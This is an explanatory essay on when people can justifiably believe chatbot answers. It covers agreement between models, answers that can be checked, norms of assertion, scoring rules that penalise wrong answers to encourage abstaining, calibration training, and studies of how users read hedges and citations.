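Models that have learned from the same texts will share some errors. If many websites repeat a myth, several models may repeat it too, as happened with some of the false claims in Full Fact's investigation. Searching the web does not make their answers independent, since the models may all find the same mistaken page.

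But the voting study suggests that models do not share all their errors. If Claude was wrong on a third of the questions and ChatGPT on a tenth, then ChatGPT was right and Claude wrong on at least 23% of all the questions. A user who consulted both would often have seen them disagree and known to look further. Magnus is therefore too pessimistic, although agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

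Agreement between models can be stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. If two models invented an obscure person's birthday at random, they would choose the same date only about once in 365 times. If both give 3 July, they probably learned it from a source, although the source could be wrong. Agreement on 1 January would be weaker evidence, since that is a natural date to guess. If the question is who holds an office, and the holder may have changed recently, agreement is very weak evidence unless at least one of the models has searched for the answer.

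### Answers that users can check

Magnus asks why anyone would consult a chatbot if they were going to look at more traditional sources anyway. One good reason is that an answer can be much harder to find than to check.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme example of an answer that is easier to check than to find. The conjecture was a long-standing claim about systems of polynomials, which take a point in space and move it to another point. It said that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the polynomials' derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another system of polynomials can move every point back. By July 2026 mathematicians had a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely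 to be found by brute force.

Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample of this kind. They need to confirm that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that the polynomials send two different points to the same place, which means the polynomials have no inverse. The belief then rests on the calculation, so it doesn't depend on how reliable Fable is, whether it can testify or whether its answer could easily have been wrong.

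Machine-checked proofs work in a similar way. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Suppose that just 1% of a model's attempted proofs are correct, and that the checker accepts all of these and one in a million of the rest. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.99%

Even a very unreliable model can give users well-justified beliefs if the check on its answers is good enough. Users still have to make sure that the checker accepted the statement they care about, since a correct proof of a badly translated theorem proves a different theorem.

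Other proofs can be checked, but not by most users. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, along with materials for verifying it. The previous best figure was 240. A reader who cannot follow the proof has to rely on ordinary human testimony from mathematicians who can.

Everyday answers also vary in how easy they are to check. A user can run a program to see whether it works, although one that passes a few tests may fail on other inputs. A user can open a cited page to confirm a date. Omissions are harder to detect, because a page about the rules in England, for example, may not mention that Scotland's are different. Pritchard's exception for users who are ready to check answers is therefore most useful where the likely error is a false statement rather than an omission.

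### Do users check?

There is much less evidence about how often people check chatbots' answers than about how often the answers are right. Magnus predicts that people often won't check them, just as most people came to rely on websites without comparing them with older media.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports research by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, which found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The consumer group Which? described trust in AI's output as already remarkably high. Yet when it scored AI tools on consumer questions for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness, the best, Perplexity, got only 71%, and ChatGPT, the most used, got 64%. High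 trust suggests that people check little, but it doesn't measure how much they check.

Many experiments measure whether people accept a system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Karnatak and colleagues point out that this measure does not show why people accepted the advice. One person may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, and another because it was confidently worded. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to record what people did before accepting the answer, such as whether they opened the source and read the relevant passage.

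Users who check only some answers can catch more errors by choosing which ones to check. Suppose that looking up a wrong answer from a chatbot reveals the error 90% of the time. A user who checks a random tenth of the answers will catch 9% of the errors. But if answers about obscure facts or recent changes make up a tenth of the total and contain half of the errors, a user who checks just those will catch 45% with the same amount of work.

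## How should a model present its claims?

A user who checks only some of a chatbot's answers has to work out which ones are likely to be wrong. The chatbot could help by wording its guesses differently from its well-supported answers. If it states an invented birthday as confidently as it states the capital of Australia, the user can't tell from the wording which answer to check.

### What a flat statement implies

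Suppose a friend tells you "Your ticket lost" and you throw it away. You then learn that your friend had not seen the results and was relying on the odds. You would probably feel misled, even if the ticket had lost. If your friend had said "Your ticket almost certainly lost", you would have no complaint, although the evidence was the same.

Philosophers explain the difference with norms of assertion, which are rules about when someone may properly state something. Timothy Williamson defends the rule that people should state only what they know. The rule explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to a flat statement, and why it sounds odd to say "The battle was in 1361, but I don't know that it was." Your friend broke the rule because someone who knows only the odds can know that the ticket almost certainly lost, but not that it lost.

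Jennifer Lackey thinks this rule is too strict, because Stella, the creationist teacher, is right to teach evolution although she does not know that it happened. Lackey proposes, roughly, that people may state what it would be reasonable for them to believe. The lottery case may not need a special rule. You already knew the odds, so your friend's remark would have been pointless unless your friend had learned something more, and you naturally assumed they had.

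That last explanation applies to chatbots even if they cannot make assertions. A user who asks for a birthday and gets an exact date will assume the date has a source. If it doesn't, the wording is misleading, whoever is to blame. A sensible aim for developers is therefore a model that states flatly only what its users would be entitled to believe on its word.

A claim can be false even with a qualification. "It was probably 3 July" is false if the model invented the date, because the chance that it is right is about one in 365. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT replied that it could mean different things but that "one of the most common meanings" was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The expansion was wrong, and the careful-sounding qualification implied some knowledge of how people use the abbreviation. Claude and DeepSeek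 gave two other wrong expansions.

### Replies to the three questions

What a user is entitled to believe depends on which account of evidence is right, so each account makes different demands on a model.

If sensitivity matters, an answer should depend on something that would have been different had the answer been false. The model should check a current source for facts that may have changed, and it should not adjust its answers to suit the user's opinions. If safety matters, the model should abstain when it could easily have given a different answer. Disagreement between repeated attempts is one sign of this. On Smith's account, the model should mark a detail as a guess if an error in it would need no explanation.

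The threshold view requires only that an answer be probable enough. But someone checking a drug dose needs a higher probability than someone doing a crossword, and the prompt may not show which of them is asking. The model should therefore give a calibrated confidence, so that users can apply their own thresholds.

Suppose that on 1 March 2026 someone put the three questions to a model that could not search. Its training data ended in January and contained nothing about the birthday. Suitable replies might be:

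| | A: capital of Australia | B: obscure person's birthday | C: mayor of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | "Canberra." | "I don't know." | "Anne Hidalgo was mayor in January. I can't check whether she still is." |
| Safety | "Canberra." | "I don't know." | "Anne Hidalgo." |
| Normic support | "Canberra." | "I have no information. Any date would be a guess." | "Anne Hidalgo, unless something unusual has happened. Her term ends this month." |
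| Threshold view | "Canberra." | "I don't know. Any date I gave would have about one chance in 365." | "Anne Hidalgo, with about 99% confidence." |

The accounts agree about A and nearly agree about B. They differ about C because a belief based on the model's answer on 1 March was insensitive but probably still safe. By 27 March, the day before Anne Hidalgo left office, a defender of safety would want a warning too. If the model could search, the answer "Anne Hidalgo, according to the city's website today" should have satisfied everyone on 1 March.

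The accounts also differ about the little-known Brazilian footballer's mother tongue. On the threshold view, "Portuguese" is a good answer if it is probable enough, while on the others it is a guess from what most Brazilians speak. The model could reply, "Probably Portuguese, like most Brazilians, but I have nothing about him in particular." This gives a rough probability and makes clear that the evidence is statistical, which "98%" alone would not. It also suggests what to look for, such as an interview with the player. But a model's description of where an answer came from may be wrong, so a link to a source is better when there is one.

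### A scoring rule that rewards abstaining

Whether models reply in these ways depends partly on how developers test them. Kalai and colleagues compare the usual tests to a multiple-choice exam, where a guess might be right and a blank earns nothing. A model that guesses whenever it is asked for a birthday will occasionally be right, so it will score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, which favours guessing.

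Some exams discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, is one example, and the American SAT used to do the same. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar rule for language models. The test sets a confidence target *t* between 0 and 1, and then awards

- 1 point for a correct answer;
- 0 points for "I don't know";
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

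Suppose that an answer has a probability *c* of being right. The expected score for giving it is

*c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

= [*c*(1 − *t*) − *t*(1 − *c*)] / (1 − *t*)

= (*c* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Since 1 − *t* is positive, the expected score is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. "I don't know" always scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds the target.

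If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. One that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A random guess at a birthday would lose 2.99 points on average.

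Other scales can create the same incentive. A test could award 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − *t* points for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. If *c* is the probability that the answer is right, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when *c* − (1 − *c*) > 0.4, which means *c* is above 70%.

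Kalai and colleagues also want the test to state the penalty in each question, so that models can adapt to it. The right penalty depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. They admit that real users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated penalties well might still misjudge how cautious to be with ordinary requests.

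The rule fits the threshold view closely, but it doesn't measure what the other accounts require. If a model guesses every Brazilian footballer's mother tongue from what most Brazilians speak, and is right 98% of the time, it will score very well under the rule at *t* = 0.75. The rule would stop the model from inventing birthdays, but it would still allow answers that, like a market share, provide only statistical evidence.

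### Does penalising errors change the results?

Penalizing errors can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got only 16.0% right, but it abstained on most of the rest and got 20.8% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2.

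Kalai and colleagues also tested how scoring affects the case for adopting a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. Without any mention of penalties in the question, the results were roughly these:

| | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
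| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard greatly reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. When the questions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Newer models abstain much more on hard questions, but these results show that a model told the penalty may still answer when it should abstain.

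A scoring rule that penalizes errors gives a model an incentive to answer only when it is confident enough, but does not ensure that the model knows its chances of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out. A model may also fail to act on the confidence it reports. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests for this by telling models the penalty for an error, but not how confident they should be before answering, and asking them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, a model that reports 60% confidence and still answers should expect to lose 3 points. The paper found a gap between the models' scores and the scores they would have achieved by following their reported confidence.

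### Training a model to follow a target

Earlier researchers tried to train a single model to follow whatever target the prompt gave, but it behaved much the same at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a detail of the training method. The method samples several replies to a question, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

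Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions. If an error loses 1 point, the scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If an error loses 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. The size still affects the adjusted scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

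He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the large penalties at high targets dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled them down during training. The scaling multiplied all the scores at a given target by the same positive number, so answering was still the better choice only when the probability of being right exceeded the target.

They tested a small open model on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This shows that one model can learn to respond to different targets. But a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got only about 81%.

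### Have tests adopted such rules?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Some evaluators have since begun to penalise errors. Anthropic has reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This is the proposed rule with *t* fixed at 0.5. Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience test has the same penalty.

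Combined rankings have changed less. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index in November 2026 combined nine tests. AA-Omniscience counted for 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers on questions the model failed to get right. Under these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and 5% wrong, answering one more raises this part of its score only if the answer is more than about 60% likely to be right. That incentive is reasonable, though the threshold depends on how the model did on the other questions.

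But another 10% of the index came from a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, which gives credit only for correct answers, so a model still gains by guessing. Outside the index, the company runs a much harsher legal test, which gives no credit for a piece of work that contains any material hallucination. Tests have partly adopted penalties, but the main proposal, to state a target in the questions of established tests, has had less effect on the rankings.

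### Confidence in numbers

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best answer along with a probability. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make these probabilities less accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore added a Brier score to the reward, so that the model lost marks when its stated confidence was far from the outcome. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected Brier score is

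*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term does not depend on *q*, so the model does best by stating *q* = *p*. In the experiments, this training substantially improved calibration without much loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question it had not covered.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a false answer to every question and attached 0% confidence to each. A model that gave only true answers, also with 0% confidence, would be as badly calibrated as possible. For the obscure birthday, a calibrated reply would be accurate but silly: "I'm 1/365 certain that it's 3 July."

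A vaguer answer is often better than a precise one that is unlikely to be true. If a model has some evidence that Adam Kalai was born in the autumn but none about the day, it can answer "sometime in the autumn". That claim is true, and the user may be entitled to believe it. A test that accepts only an exact date would mark it wrong.

### Can users hear the difference?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge from a reply how likely it is to be right. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63%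 of them right.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They did not see the models' own confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was between 75% and 78% for the models' confidence, but only 59% or 60% for the participants' estimates. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the participants. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

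The other 179 participants read explanations in which the model was told to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. These phrases strongly affected the probabilities participants gave, which were lowest for answers that began "I am not sure" and highest for those that began "I am sure". Participants also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a confidence phrase. But the long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

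Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the first group. The researchers selected these cases afterwards instead of running a new experiment, but the result is good evidence that people understand hedges when the hedges are informative.

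The better estimates did not help participants choose better answers. Most lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful is not much use without a better source, but chatbot users can usually find one by opening a website or asking a pharmacist.

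### Do citations support the claims?

A citation seems better than a hedge because it lets the user check the claim, but it can also make people trust an answer they haven't checked. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased users' trust even when the citations were random.

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in the engines' answers. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they accompanied. A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found serious problems with sources in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Both studies tested older systems, so the rates are probably out of date,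 but the kinds of error are still worth checking for.

A citation justifies a belief only if the page exists, supports the claim, and is reliable about it. The second condition is easy to overlook, because a page about the right subject looks convincing in a list of links. For question C the page must also be recent. Developers could help by showing the page's date and quoting the relevant sentence, so that users can check whether the page supports the answer without reading all of it.

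### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, although most of them worked at OpenAI. It is compatible with any positive penalty for errors, so a model could follow it by answering whenever it was at least 1% confident, or only when it was at least 99% confident.

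The first version, from May 2024, also ranked hedged answers. Its order, from best to worst, was a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instead wants Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or does not know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

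These guidelines can lead to different replies. Suppose a model outputs "I have no idea, but perhaps 3 July" and the date is wrong. The reply fits Anthropic's guideline because it conveys the right level of confidence, but it is worse than no answer under OpenAI's 2024 ranking. OpenAI's ranking seems better for an invented birthday, because the date adds nothing. Anthropic's guideline works better for a difficult diagnosis, where a doctor may want to hear about a possibility with only a 20% chance of being right.

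Neither approach lets users choose how cautious the model should be. Clark and colleagues studied the two companies' policies and products in 2025. They concluded that users had no adequate way to specify how they wanted information presented, and no tool to check whether a model had followed their wishes. Many relied on prompts that other users had shared online, without evidence that the prompts worked. Letting users set a confidence target would be one improvement, provided the model met it.

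In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) propose broader standards. They argue that trustworthy AI systems must be demonstrably competent, open to being shown wrong, and intellectually virtuous in their behavior. They also want technical systems that record where information came from. Dated sources and precise claims fit the first two requirements, because a user can test "the city's website named her as mayor today" more easily than "she is believed to be mayor".

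### A legal duty to tell the truth

In 2024 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell asked whether the law should go further and require developers to make models that tell the truth. They were concerned about "careless speech", their term for output such as confident replies with small errors, oversimplifications or missing references. Each reply may do little harm, but together they could damage what a society knows. They found that existing European duties to tell the truth were limited, and proposed a new one for companies that provide language models.

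A duty to reduce errors and mark uncertain claims would be more workable for companies than a duty never to produce a false statement, which would be impossible to meet because even careful sources make mistakes. Regulators could use something like Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to test whether companies comply. For disputed questions, somebody would also have to decide what counts as true. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies do this through open and democratic processes, which may be too slow for breaking news.

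Such a duty could also reduce the legal value of general disclaimers. OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's defamation claim partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. But the same warning accompanies every answer, so it cannot help a user tell an invented accusation from an accurate summary.

### Will users ignore the hedges?

If a model hedged every answer, users would soon stop noticing. They would be right to, because a hedge that accompanies true and false answers equally often is no evidence about either. The solution is to hedge selectively. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. It hedges 200 answers, which include 80 of the wrong ones:

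| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Not hedged | 780 | 20 | 2.5% |

A user who checks only the hedged answers will look up a fifth of the total and can catch up to four fifths of the errors. The absence of a hedge is also informative, since an unhedged answer has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all answers.

The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments took hedges into account, but each saw only 40 questions and had the task of judging whether the answers were right. People who use a chatbot every day for other purposes may pay less attention to hedges, and the experiments do not show how they would react to them after several months.

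A hedge also cannot make an unsafe answer safe. If a model outputs "perhaps 3 July" for a birthday and the date happens to be right, a user who believes the birthday is 3 July has still been lucky. But a hedge can give the user a different claim to believe. "He probably grew up speaking Portuguese" could not easily have been false, even if this footballer might easily have grown up speaking German, so a user who believes only the qualified claim has a safe belief.

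This works only if users remember the "probably". They may drop it when they repeat the answer to someone else, or forget it when they return to the answer a week later. This matters little for harmless facts. But if ChatGPT had written that Walters "may have embezzled money", it would still have connected him with a crime for no reason, and some readers would have remembered only the crime. A model should leave out a claim like that when it has no evidence for it.
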